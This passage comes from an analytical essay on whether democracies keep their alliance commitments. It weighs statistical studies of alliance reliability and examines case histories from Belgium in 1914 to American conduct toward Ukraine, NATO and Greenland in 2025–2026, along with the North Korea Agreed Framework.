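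It also finds that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, particularly those with several members, but it attributes the low figure for multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases. Storm's list fits this pattern, as the Arab League accounts for a third of the larger alliances' failures. Leaving out the League's seven cases would barely improve the overall record in that list, to 5 of 36 defence pacts honoured, or 14 per cent. Related cases may explain why large alliances look especially bad, but they don't explain why two-member pacts in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data also did much worse after 1945.

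The newer estimate of two thirds is about 17 percentage points higher than Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's estimate of one half, although the two cover much of the same history. In Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay's data, democracies and other states differ by 23 points. Choices about which wars count, what a treaty required and how much help was enough can therefore change a fulfilment rate by nearly as much as the difference between regimes that researchers are trying to measure.

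## Why the studies disagree

Leeds found that before 1945 democracies kept more of their wartime promises than autocracies did, but in the data that run to 1991 they kept fewer. Governments may have changed their behaviour. The results could also conflict because enemies attack only the alliances they expect to fail, because democracies are in safer places or promise less, or because researchers overlook help that stops short of fighting. Each of these would distort the figures differently, so each fits some results better than others.

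### Enemies choose which alliances to test

Alastair Smith argued in 1995 that aggressors avoid attacking states whose allies seem likely to fight, so the wars that researchers study include a disproportionate number of unreliable alliances. This lowers the measured reliability of every kind of state. It can make democracies look worse than autocracies only if it leaves out a larger share of democracies' reliable promises than of autocracies'. Storm cites some evidence that it does, from research by Raymond Kuo in which alliances never tested by war tended to have more democratic members, which also traded more.

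The distortion may have grown over time, since war tested 53 per cent of defence pacts between 1816 and 1944 but only 19 per cent afterwards. We can roughly estimate the possible range of reliability in each period by applying the fulfilment rates for individual cases to whole pacts. In the earlier period, about 62 per cent of the tested pacts held, which is 33 per cent of all pacts. The untested 47 per cent might all have held or all have failed, so the true share of reliable pacts lies between 33 and 80 per cent. In the later period, about 12 per cent of the tested pacts held, which is 2 per cent of all pacts, and the untested 81 per cent widen the range to between 2 and 83 per cent. Although the recorded rate fell from 62 to 12 per cent, the underlying reliability could have stayed the same or collapsed.

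Berkemeier and Fuhrmann noticed that major powers seldom appear in their data and suggested that nuclear weapons may have made attacks on them rarer. The American record fits this suggestion. Between 1945 and 2003 the United States promised to defend 71 states through 19 alliances, but the five cases that Storm counts as tests of those promises involve only four treaties, none with a European state.

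Smith's argument is weaker if threatened states can make up for an unreliable ally. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states with unreliable partners sign more alliances as a hedge, and that aggressors can see this. Suppose one state has a single ally with a 70 per cent chance of helping, while its neighbour has three allies, each with an independent 40 per cent chance. The neighbour has a 78 per cent chance of getting help from at least one ally, so it may be the less tempting target even though each of its allies is less reliable. If it were attacked anyway, researchers would record that most of its allies stayed away.

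Gartzke and Gleditsch tried to correct for selection with two linked equations, one predicting whether an alliance faces a war and the other predicting whether the ally helps if it does. Both equations leave out factors nobody can measure, such as a government's private determination. The model estimates how strongly the omitted factors in the two equations are correlated, and uses this to adjust for differences between the alliances that face wars and those that don't. Across 42,131 observations, alliances that included a democracy saw fewer wars, as they would if enemies thought democracies reliable. But democracies were still less likely to help when war came.

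This is strong evidence against Smith's explanation only if the model is believable. That is doubtful, because the model estimates the correlation between the omitted factors at 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The estimate is also positive, while Smith's argument implies a negative correlation. If enemies avoid attacking states with determined allies, an ally's hidden determination should make war less likely and help more likely.

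Some positive correlation is plausible, because a general war such as the First World War involves many alliances and draws in many allies. A correlation of 0.99 is much harder to believe. Suppose 1 per cent of alliances face war in a year, and allies help in 15 per cent of those wars. If almost the same hidden factors decide whether war comes and whether allies help, the allies that help are the most extreme 15 per cent of that 1 per cent. The model would then imply that if wars struck alliances at random, only about one ally in 670 would help.

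An estimate so close to the limit often means that the data contain too little information to separate the two equations. Models like this work best with a variable that affects whether war breaks out but not whether the ally helps. Such variables are hard to find, since distance, military power and the enemy's aims all affect both. Chiba and colleagues avoided the problem by using a method that doesn't need such a variable. Gartzke and Gleditsch themselves advise caution about their correction, which neither confirms nor refutes Smith's explanation.

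### Democracies in safer places

Alliances with democratic members may also face fewer wars because nobody nearby wants to attack them. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that democracies seem more reliable because they cluster in peaceful regions, where allies seldom have to act on their promises. Their main example, in a summary for general readers, is Western Europe, where a long history of violence gave way to a long peace once states had resolved their conflicts. Autocracies more often still have territorial disputes with their neighbours.

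An example with invented numbers shows how large an effect this could have. Suppose every state, democratic or not, has a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of breaking an alliance in a peaceful region and a 5 per cent risk in a dangerous one. If 75 per cent of democracies' alliances are in peaceful regions, but only 30 per cent of autocracies' alliances are, the average yearly risk is about 1.6 per cent for democracies and 3.7 per cent for autocracies. The democracies' risk is 55 per cent lower, which happens to match the reduction Leeds and Savun reported, even though democracy makes no difference within either kind of region.

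Researchers usually handle this problem by adding a measure of danger to the equation alongside the measure of democracy. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, a related working paper, object that this treats danger and democracy as separate causes, when danger partly determines whether a state is democratic. A state that fears invasion builds a large army and concentrates power, which favours autocracy, while a safe state can spend less on soldiers and let power disperse. Gibler and Tir, in *Territorial Peace and Democratic Clustering*, argue that when neighbours settle a border, the threat between them falls, power becomes less centralised, and democracies emerge close together.

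The working paper uses a split-population model to deal with this. Medical researchers use such models when a treatment cures some patients, who will never relapse, while the rest remain at risk. A doctor can't tell the two groups apart while everyone is well. The model therefore estimates both the probability that a patient is still at risk and the probability that an at-risk patient will relapse. Similarly, an alliance that has lasted thirty years may have loyal members, or it may never have been in danger. With this model, the working paper found democracies no more reliable than other states.

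The 2023 article reaches the same conclusion from data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. When Nieman and Gibler modelled regime type and the surrounding environment jointly, the level of threat, not democracy, accounted for reliability. In an earlier version, *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (2019), Gibler and Nieman separated alliances meant to deter an attack from those with other goals. They found that deterrent alliances were particularly unreliable and that most of the reliable ones were in places that were already peaceful. A threatened state would therefore overestimate the reliability of its own alliance if it judged by the average for all alliances.

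Geography helps explain why democracies do well in studies of how long alliances last but not in the later wartime data. The duration studies include alliances that never faced a war, while the wartime studies include only states that were attacked. But geography can't easily explain Leeds's result for 1816 to 1944, because war tested every commitment in that data and democracies still did better. Nor does it explain why democracies would do worse than autocracies after 1945, since the two should do about equally well if only geography mattered.

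The argument also depends on peace coming before democracy. If democracies are better at settling borders, they create part of the calm in their neighbourhoods, and a model that attributes all of it to geography gives them too little credit. An estimate of whether the spread of democracy makes alliances last longer should include the calm that democracy produces. But a state with a hostile neighbour needs to know how an ally behaves in dangerous conditions, so the adjusted comparison is more useful to it. Even then the evidence is indirect, because Nieman and Gibler studied how alliances ended, not whether allies fought.

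Nieman and Gibler still think Finland and Sweden were right to seek NATO membership, because alliances deter by combining their members' forces. But an ally's forces deter an enemy only if the enemy thinks the ally may use them. An ally with 100 brigades and a 20 per cent chance of sending them adds the same expected strength as one with 25 brigades and an 80 per cent chance.

They also point out that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. They take this as a sign that Poland doubted the promise. It may have, but a state that trusted its allies completely might also have bought more weapons after an invasion next door. DiGiuseppe and Poast found that states with democratic allies spend less on defence than other states, but this doesn't imply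 that a state's spending will stay low when a threat grows.

### Careful promises

Democracies may sign different kinds of treaties from non-democracies. Chiba and colleagues estimate that an alliance founded entirely by non-democracies has a 20 per cent chance of promising only consultation, if its other features are average. The chance rises to 35 per cent if half the founders are democracies and to 55 per cent if they all are. The pattern held when they left out NATO, alliances from the Cold War, or alliances with the United States, so it isn't just a product of American policy after 1945.

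A consultation pact can let a government stay out of a war without breaking its word. The 1912 agreement between Britain and France explicitly allowed this, even though their military staffs planned for joint action. Britain fought when Germany attacked France in 1914, but if it had stayed out, a study of broken promises could not have counted that as a violation.

A state can therefore look reliable by promising less. For example, two protectors might each have one ally that is attacked ten times. The first protector has promised to help against any attack, and does so six times. The second has promised to help only against one enemy, which is responsible for four of the attacks, and helps in those four. The second protector has kept all its promises and the first only 60 per cent, but the first protector's ally got help more often.

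This also makes it hard to tell what a treaty achieves. It may change what a government does when war comes, or the governments that sign may be the ones that would have helped anyway. Chiba and colleagues argue that the two effects go together, because a government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise is choosier about what it signs. They see something similar in human rights treaties. States that expect domestic institutions to enforce a treaty may hesitate to sign it, while others sign readily and then violate it.

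Chiba and colleagues think careful treaty drafting helps to explain why Leeds disagrees with Gartzke and Gleditsch, because Gartzke and Gleditsch's main test ignored treaty terms. But Chiba and colleagues also describe it as a test of defence pacts. If so, the limits that democracies write into their defence pacts could have affected the result, but treaties that promised only consultation could not.

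We can roughly estimate how much those limits matter. In Chiba and colleagues' results, the odds that a defence pact has limits are about 2.7 times as high when all its founders are democracies as when none are. If 40 per cent of pacts among non-democracies had limits, about 64 per cent of those among democracies would. Suppose that a pact with limits covers half as many wars as one without, and that allies never join wars their treaties don't cover. Then pacts among non-democracies would cover 80 per cent of wars, and pacts among democracies would cover 68 per cent.

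Gartzke and Gleditsch found that non-democratic allies joined in 16.3 per cent of cases and democratic allies in 6 per cent. If democracies kept their promises equally well, the difference in coverage would reduce their rate to about 13.8 per cent, or to 9.7 per cent if the limits excluded every war in the data. Careful drafting therefore probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. However, the estimate behind this calculation is imprecise. At the upper end of its confidence interval, drafting would account for the whole gap if the limits excluded every war.

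Drafting can't explain the result of Gartzke and Gleditsch's other test in the same way, because that test accounted for treaty terms. Chiba and colleagues object instead that its data came from an unpublished and incomplete update of ATOP. They report that applying Leeds's 2003 design to the same data makes the link between democracy and violation disappear. Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay's statistically insignificant estimate came from the same update.

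Leeds wrote or co-wrote all three papers on that side of the dispute, so this verdict is not neutral. But it is a specific claim about one dataset, and other researchers can check it. It also weakens the best evidence that democracies break more of their written promises, because a finding that depends on which other factors researchers include is not strong evidence by itself.

In Mattes's account, a democratic government may choose a firm defence pact because it fears its successor won't support the alliance. That could make firm pacts look less effective than they are. Suppose governments sign loose pacts when 80 per cent of likely successors would help even without a pact, and firm ones when only 40 per cent would. If a firm pact raises that 40 per cent to 60, allies with loose pacts will still get help more often, even though the firm pact made more difference.

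A government can also protect itself with vague wording. Storm reports that almost all American bilateral defence treaties require each side only to "act" in accordance with its constitutional processes. President Eisenhower, under whom the United States joined more than a third of its post-war defence alliances, was particularly wary of binding commitments after the Second World War and Korea. Political scientists can classify such wording separately, as Brett Benson did in a count cited by Chiba and colleagues. He found that 45 of 260 defence pacts made only "probabilistic" commitments, worded to leave doubt about whether the members would fight.

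Vague wording and explicit limits in treaties affect the statistics differently. If a treaty names one enemy and another attacks, researchers drop the case. If a treaty requires its members only to "act", the case stays in the data, and researchers may record a violation when an ally sends ships that don't fight. If democracies relied more on vague wording after 1945, their measured reliability could have fallen without any change in how much they helped. This is a conjecture, but the American treaty with Taiwan roughly fits it.

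### Help that stops short of war

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data record the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis as a violation by the United States. Storm's account shows the decisions behind that classification, starting with whether there was a war at all.

Their list of wars includes only conflicts with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. China fired 474,910 artillery rounds at the Kinmen islands between 23 August and 6 October, causing 2,596 military casualties, of whom 489 died. That is below the threshold, so the case also depends on deaths elsewhere in the fighting. If American help had ended the crisis a little sooner, it might not have counted as a war, and the violation would not have been in the data. Under these rules, help short of fighting can't count as a success, because a crisis it ends quickly is left out and one it ends slowly is recorded as a violation.

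Researchers then had to decide whether China's attack triggered the treaty. Shelling, a blockade and an attempt to seize an island clearly amount to an armed attack. But the treaty covered Taiwan and the Pescadores, a nearby island group, and left other territory to later agreement. In 1957 the National Security Council, like Congress earlier, let the president decide whether defending Taiwan required holding the offshore islands.

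During the crisis, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that securing the islands had "increasingly become related to the defense of Taiwan". Storm treats this as further confirmation that the United States considered itself obliged to defend them, and concludes that the attack did invoke the alliance. That is a reasonable reading of American policy, but it means that the promise covered the islands only because the United States had decided that they mattered. A state that can decide for itself what its promise covers will seldom have to break it.

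Another difficulty is that analysts disagree about whether the treaty created a legal duty to use force. Some think that, strictly speaking, it didn't, but the few detailed legal analyses that Storm found conclude that it did. American officials deliberately left this uncertain because they wanted China to fear that the United States would fight, but didn't want Taiwan to feel safe enough to start a war. For the same reason, they didn't tell Taiwan about their plans for nuclear strikes.

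The United States did a great deal short of fighting. Besides the missiles, the enlarged fleet and the convoys, on 17 September it landed three howitzers on Kinmen that could fire nuclear shells. The secretary of the air force then announced that American forces were ready to use nuclear weapons against mainland China. Using a standard classification of military action, Storm counts this as threatening and displaying force, but not using it.

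The five American aircraft carriers had far more people aboard than the 1,000 troops that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules require, but they stayed out of the fighting, so the United States did not count as a participant. Storm points out that if the Chinese torpedo boats had fired on the destroyer Hopewell, its crew would have been free to fire back, and the United States would have become directly involved. The American score therefore depended partly on a Chinese decision to retreat. An ally with more frightening warships may end up with a worse record because those ships are less likely to have to fire.

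Storm would measure reliability by degrees and give credit for achieving the alliance's aim. Taiwan did keep the islands, although China resumed shelling them on odd-numbered days after 25 October. But its ally may not have been the reason, because Taiwan might have kept them with much less help if China had never meant to land troops. To score outcomes, a researcher would need to know what the enemy intended, which is usually harder to find out than whether an ally sent troops.

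She also suggests looking at what allies do in peacetime, such as basing troops on a partner's territory and planning with its forces. After 1945, the United States permanently stationed as many as 193,000 soldiers in Europe. That presence and its bases in Japan are better evidence of commitment than the survival of a treaty alone. But a government could still withdraw its troops as a war approached.

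A broader definition of help would raise the American score, but it would not necessarily favour democracies. A scale that credited the United States for arming Taiwan would also have to credit autocracies for arming their allies, as the Soviet Union did when it supplied the fighters that the Chinese pilots flew in 1958. Measurement can explain democracies' lower scores only if democracies send help short of war more often than autocracies do, or if researchers miss more of the help that democracies send.

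Correcting the 1958 case alone would make little difference to the comparison between regimes. The figures in the previous section imply that democracies fulfilled about 20 of their roughly 60 commitments in the data to 1991. They would have needed to fulfil about 34 to match the 57 per cent rate of other states. To close the gap, researchers would have to find that about 14 of the democratic violations were really fulfilments, and that none of the autocratic ones were. Storm's review is much stronger evidence against the claim that the United States never keeps its promises than against the comparison between regimes.

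### The studies side by side

The results below depend heavily on the yardstick, and several of them pool a democracy's promises to autocracies with its promises to other democracies.

| Study | Period | Yardstick | Partners compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaubatz | 1815–1965 | How long alliances last | Two democracies, mixed pairs, two non-democracies | Alliances between two democracies last longest, with no general advantage for democracies |
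| Bennett | 1816–1984 | How long alliances last | Members taken together | Democracy matters on one measure but not on another |
| Leeds and Savun | Formed 1816–1989, followed to 2001 | Breach | None, one or two democracies in a two-member alliance | Lower risk of breach with more democracies |
| *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* | 1919–2001 | Early ending after a leader with different supporters takes power | Any partner in a two-member alliance | Higher risk in autocracies, no change in democracies |
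| Nieman and Gibler | 1920–2001 | How alliances end, with regime and threat modelled together | Alliances in peaceful and dangerous places | Threat matters, regime does not |
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | Fulfilment of invoked treaties | Any partner | Democracies more reliable |
| Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay | 1816–1991 | Fulfilment of invoked treaties | Any partner | Democracies worse in the raw figures, no significant difference after adjustment |
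| Gartzke and Gleditsch, COW data | To the early 1990s | Joining an ally's war, whatever the treaty requires | Any partner | Democracies join less often, but the difference could easily be chance |
| Gartzke and Gleditsch, ATOP data | To the early 1990s | Violation of invoked treaties | Any partner | Democracies have 2.5 times the odds of violation, in preliminary data |
| Chiba and colleagues | 1815–2003 | What treaties promise | Share of founders that are democracies | More democracies, more treaties that promise only consultation or limited help |

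## Case histories of promises to allies and to adversaries

Unlike a fulfilment rate, an individual case can sometimes show why a government kept or broke its word, if cabinet papers or letters have survived. The best-known cases are famous partly because they ended badly, so the share of promises kept among them would not be a meaningful rate. Even in famous cases, the reasons are often disputed. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026), an article on when a state may rightly break a defence promise, relies on invented cases partly because evidence about the reasoning behind real breaches is often missing or contested.

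### Britain and Belgium, 1914

In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, Austria, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed articles that made Belgium "an independent and perpetually neutral State". Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, signed for Britain, and the Crown could ratify the treaty without a vote in Parliament. Fewer than one British man in five could vote at the time. Britain was therefore barely democratic when it made the promise, but much more democratic by 1914, when Germany invaded Belgium and Britain had to decide whether to keep its promise.

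The treaty did not specify what a guarantor had to do if another guarantor invaded. At the end of July 1914 Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, told the king that the cabinet considered the response more a matter of policy than of legal obligation. Most of his Liberal ministers did not want to go to war for France. But on 2 August they agreed that a substantial violation of Belgian neutrality would compel Britain to act. That evening Germany demanded passage through Belgium. Germany invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. Two ministers left the government permanently.

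Britain also had other reasons to fight. It had long wanted to keep any great power from controlling the coast across the Channel, and the Conservative opposition had already offered to support a war alongside France and Russia. If the cabinet had split, a government that included Conservatives would probably have entered the war anyway. The treaty probably mattered most to Liberals who would have opposed a war for the balance of power but would fight for a small country Britain had promised to protect. Tomz and colleagues similarly found in surveys that a formal promise added the most support for defending countries that fewer people would otherwise have defended.

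The same treaty bound Germany, as Prussia's successor. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to the German parliament that the invasion broke international law, and that evening he called the treaty a scrap of paper. His parliament controlled neither the army nor foreign policy. Gaubatz's argument would predict this contrast between the two governments, but their interests also differed. Germany's war plan required its army to march through Belgium, while Britain's interests and its promise both favoured defending the country.

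More than 700,000 British servicemen died in the First World War. In a study of whether states keep their promises in wartime, Britain's guarantee to Belgium counts as kept, although it did not deter Germany from invading or prevent it from occupying most of the country for four years.

### France and Czechoslovakia, 1938 and 1939

France made its promises to Czechoslovakia in two treaties. The first, from 1924, required the two governments to consult each other before concluding further agreements that affected their European policy, according to a contemporary report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The second, negotiated at Locarno in October 1925, required each country to give the other "immediate aid and assistance" if Germany broke its Locarno undertakings and the breach came with "an unprovoked recourse to arms" (League of Nations, 1926). Both countries ratified the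 second treaty, and it entered into force in September 1926.

In 1925 the promise looked fairly safe. The Versailles treaty limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and kept its troops out of the Rhineland, so France could threaten Germany's industrial west if Germany attacked in the east. Germany then rearmed, and in March 1936 it sent troops back into the Rhineland and France did not resist. Britain had never promised to uphold the borders of eastern Europe, and by 1938 French leaders were unwilling to fight Germany without Britain.

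When Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, France and Britain pressed the Czechoslovak government to give it up. On 21 September their envoys told Beneš, now president, that France would not fight if he refused. France, Britain, Italy and Germany agreed on the transfer at Munich on 30 September, without a Czechoslovak representative in the talks. That is hard to reconcile with the 1924 promise of consultation.

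Whether France violated the 1925 treaty is less clear, because Czechoslovakia gave way before Germany attacked. On a strict reading, the "recourse to arms" that would have triggered the treaty never happened. France avoided having to either fight or break the treaty by persuading its ally to surrender the territory. Researchers who start from a list of wars will miss this case, so what is perhaps the best-known abandonment of an ally in the twentieth century does not lower their fulfilment rate for democracies.

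France's decision to stay out also meant that the Soviet Union had no obligation to help Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union's 1935 treaty with Czechoslovakia required it to help only if France did so first.

As part of the Munich settlement, Britain and France offered to guarantee Czechoslovakia's new borders against unprovoked aggression. On 14 March 1939 Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, and German troops occupied the Czech lands the next day. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that Britain's obligation had ended because the state whose borders it had proposed to guarantee no longer existed. France protested but did not fight.

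Changes of government don't explain this well. France had more than twenty cabinets between Locarno and Munich, from both left and right, and they all left the treaty in force. The balance of power had changed, as it had in many of the violations Leeds studied.

Voters and legislators did not punish the government for abandoning its ally either. Crowds cheered Édouard Daladier, the prime minister, when he flew home from Munich, and the Chamber of Deputies backed him by 535 votes to 75. His government fell in March 1940, after it had failed to help Finland against the Soviet Union. But by abandoning Czechoslovakia, France lost the support of a well-equipped army on Germany's eastern side, and Germany used Czech-built tanks when it invaded France in 1940.

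### South Vietnam, 1973 to 1975

The United States made its promises to South Vietnam as part of an effort to get its ally to sign a peace agreement. In October 1972 Henry Kissinger reached an agreement with North Vietnam, but South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. Nixon then sent Kissinger back to renegotiate 69 points on Thieu's behalf, according to Carland and Keefer in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume IX, Vietnam*.

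Nixon combined promises with threats. In a November conversation recorded by the U.S. State Department, Thieu's press secretary quoted an American warning that if Thieu refused, the United States would make "a separate arrangement with North Vietnam". He also cited a passage about withdrawing all American troops and cutting off aid. In December Nixon ordered heavy bombing of North Vietnam. According to DocsTeach's *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*, an archive page for teachers, one of Nixon's two motives was to show how he would respond if the North violated an agreement.

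The *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu* of 5 January 1973 promised continued assistance after the settlement and said that the United States would "respond with full force should the settlement be violated by North Vietnam". In a later letter that month, published by the State Department, Nixon assured Thieu that they would work together in peacetime to protect South Vietnam's independence, as they had in war. The parties signed the peace agreement in Paris on 27 January.

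Congress had not approved these assurances, and Nixon knew this was a problem. The Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Tape Subject Log* lists "Lack of Congressional support" among the subjects of a conversation on 3 January. In the letter two days later, Nixon cited the mood in Congress as a reason for Thieu to sign. Thieu could see that Congress was turning against the war, but he had little choice, because he risked losing American aid at once if he held out.

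In the summer of 1973 Congress voted to end funding for American combat in and over Indochina after 15 August, which ruled out the bombing that Nixon had promised. The Watergate scandal weakened him, and he resigned a year later. American aid continued at a lower level. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, President Ford asked Congress for another $722 million in military aid. Congress did not approve it, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

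This case shows why a partner should fear divided government. Congress could block help just by not passing a bill, so nobody needed to repudiate a promise. Many legislators did not know exactly what Nixon had promised, because the letters became public only as South Vietnam was collapsing. The secrecy also meant that leaders faced no public penalty for breaking the promises.

But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. A protocol to the SEATO treaty, which the Senate approved in 1955, extended the treaty's protection to South Vietnam. The United States had limited its commitment to cases of communist aggression, which did not rule out an attack by communist North Vietnam. It had therefore publicly promised, in a ratified treaty, to act in accordance with its constitutional processes, but by 1975 those processes led to a refusal. After years of war, Congress might well have refused even if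 Nixon had published every letter.

We also cannot know whether Nixon would have ordered the bombing if he had stayed in office and had the money to do it. South Vietnam suffered by far the most from the broken assurance, but the United States lost influence too. Thailand asked American forces to leave, and SEATO's members dissolved the organisation in 1977.

### American conduct towards allies since January 2025

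Historians do not yet have the private letters and cabinet papers that would explain American decisions since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The government's actions are clearer than its intentions, and its statements have changed within days.

The Trump administration's sharpest withdrawal of help affected Ukraine, which has no defence treaty with the United States. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but not to arm Ukraine if another country attacked it. After an angry meeting between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky at the end of February 2025, the administration paused military aid on 3 March and then stopped sharing intelligence. It resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

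The 2025 pause in aid to Ukraine disappointed a partner that had come to rely on the help and put pressure on it in negotiations, though it did not violate a treaty. In 1975 Congress had refused to provide aid that the president wanted to send, whereas in 2025 the president held up weapons that Congress had already funded. Pausing intelligence was even easier because it required no vote and took effect at once. By December 2026 much of the support had become sales. Infokava's *Rubio warns at NATO of rising risk the war will spread* describes an arrangement under which other allies buy American weapons for Ukraine.

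NATO members do have a treaty, though Article 5 lets each decide what help to give. No member has invoked it since 2001, so the United States has had no occasion to fulfil or violate it under Trump. The evidence is what American officials have said about a future war and what forces the United States keeps in Europe.

At the Hague summit in June 2025, the United States and the other NATO members reaffirmed their "ironclad" commitment to collective defence and agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035. This gave Trump largely what he had demanded, as WTOP News' *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026) reports. But he did not then treat the commitment as settled. American officials linked protection to allies' loyalty in August 2026, according to ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026), an Estonian report that cites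 Clash Report.

The messages remained inconsistent in the following months. Russian objects entered Polish airspace on 20 November 2026. Nine days later Trump reaffirmed his commitment to Article 5 in a phone call with Poland's president, according to the Polish president's office. On 2 December a reporter asked whether he was committed to defending NATO allies, and he replied that "they know what has to happen" before turning to defence spending. N1's *Trumpa pitali hoće li Washington braniti saveznike u NATO-u* reports both statements.

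A vague answer need not mean that the United States would stay out. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the alliance deliberately keeps some ambiguity about Article 5 and that Russia knows where the red lines are. American officials also deliberately kept Taiwan uncertain in 1958. But NATO's usual ambiguity is about what would trigger a response and what form it would take, while Trump's answer left open whether the United States would help at all. It is much harder for an ally to plan when it doesn't know whether any help will come than when it doesn't know whether that help will be aircraft or troops.

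American forces in Europe have changed less than American rhetoric about them. They number nearly 80,000, according to Infokava. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the American defence department, announced a six-month review of their deployment, but it was delayed into 2027, according to Radio Free Europe. European diplomats expected cuts of 5,000 to 10,000 troops, roughly 6 to 13 per cent of the total, while a senior State Department official said that no big changes were likely. Such cuts would leave a large force and would not breach the treaty, which does not require the United States to base troops in Europe.

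Allies have nevertheless begun to act as if they have doubts. Diplomats told reporters that uncertainty about American support was discouraging European governments from requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which are open to any member that feels threatened. A government might reasonably worry that a weak American response at such a meeting would reveal more to Russia than not meeting at all. If so, a promise can lose some of its value even if no attack occurs.

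Poland wanted allies to shoot down Russian missiles before they reached NATO airspace, and Euronews' *Rubio meets NATO ministers amid deepening divisions over Russia* (2026) reports that NATO members disagreed. N1 adds that Poland said it would send troops to the Baltic states without waiting for the alliance to activate Article 5. This suggests that Poland doesn't want to depend on a collective decision, but it doesn't prove that Poland distrusts the United States specifically, since waiting for more than thirty governments to agree could be dangerous even if all of them were reliable.

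### Greenland

The dispute over Greenland involved a less familiar risk, that an ally may itself become the threat. Greenland is a self-governing territory within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2026 Trump refused to rule out economic pressure or military force to gain control of the territory (Mediafax, *Danemarca aprobă în unanimitate acordul lui Trump privind Groenlanda*, 2026). He later withdrew the threats and said he supported the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future.

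Article 1 of NATO's treaty also commits members to settle disputes peacefully and to refrain from threatening or using force in ways inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. A refusal to rule out force arguably breaches that commitment, and is at least hard to reconcile with it. Yet in the war-based data, only an actual attack on Denmark would count as a violation.

In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a settlement that amends a 1951 defence agreement (White House, *AGREEMENT BETWEEN THE GOVERNMENT OF THE UNITED STATES OF AMERICA*, 2026). Trump had announced that it would give the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs" in Greenland (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.*, 2026). The terms are more modest. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đan Mạch thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với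 Mỹ và Greenland* (2026) describes new American defence areas in the south and east and a rule that only NATO members may establish military facilities on the island. Denmark keeps sovereignty, and the agreement would remain in force if Greenland became independent.

Greenland's parliament approved the deal by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none, hoping to end the standoff (Jacobsen and Little 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*). The US Senate did not need to vote, and only the executive has approved the agreement on the American side. It is uncertain whether this makes the American commitment less durable, since Leeds and Savun found that ratified treaties were no less likely to end in breach.

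Some experts cited by Mediafax think the agreement adds little to the rights the United States already had. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks it may be only a first step, because the United States could use it to seek more influence over security and natural resources. If the first view is right, the threats damaged American credibility for a small gain, but if Rasmussen is right, pressure on an ally worked and a future president might try it again.

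NATO may well survive the strain. Charles Kupchan, a former adviser to President Obama, argues in *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that rising European defence budgets and lasting common interests make the alliance more likely to endure than collapse. Because his argument rests on shared interests, it is less reassuring for an ally whose interests have diverged from America's, as Denmark's did over Greenland.

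### Promises to rivals

The alliance statistics cover very few promises between adversaries. ATOP includes non-aggression and neutrality pacts, some of which rivals sign, but most bargains between hostile states exchange disarmament for aid, trade or better relations. These bargains are not alliances, so the fulfilment rates exclude them. Research on mixed alliances does not fill the gap, because an autocracy that signs a defence pact with a democracy is usually on good terms with it.

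The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. Under it, each side would act in stages over about a decade while watching what the other did.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant | It did so, under international inspection, until December 2002 |
| North Korea would take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned uranium enrichment | It secretly pursued enrichment, though how far it had got by 2002 is disputed |
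| The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and nobody finished the reactors |
| The United States would arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Deliveries continued until late 2002, often behind schedule |
| Both would move towards normal political and economic relations | The United States eased some sanctions in 2000, but the two never opened embassies |

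The Clinton administration did not submit the Framework to the Senate as a treaty. Clinton wrote to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, that he would use the full powers of his office to get the reactors provided, but that Congress would have to approve any direct American provision. Less than three weeks after the signing, the Republicans won control of both houses. Many of them disliked the deal, and Congress restricted the money for it. George W. Bush, who was also sceptical of the deal, became president in 2001 and called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" a year later.

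In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment and said its representatives had admitted to it. North Korea denied making the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

American critics of North Korea point to the enrichment programme, which was a serious breach on any ordinary reading of the 1992 declaration. North Korea's defenders reply that the reactors were years late and that the promised political relations had not materialised. Both complaints have some merit, but the secret enrichment was more serious than the delays because it undermined the purpose of the agreement, while a late reactor could still be finished. Even so, the freeze on plutonium held for eight years,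 and ending the agreement removed it.

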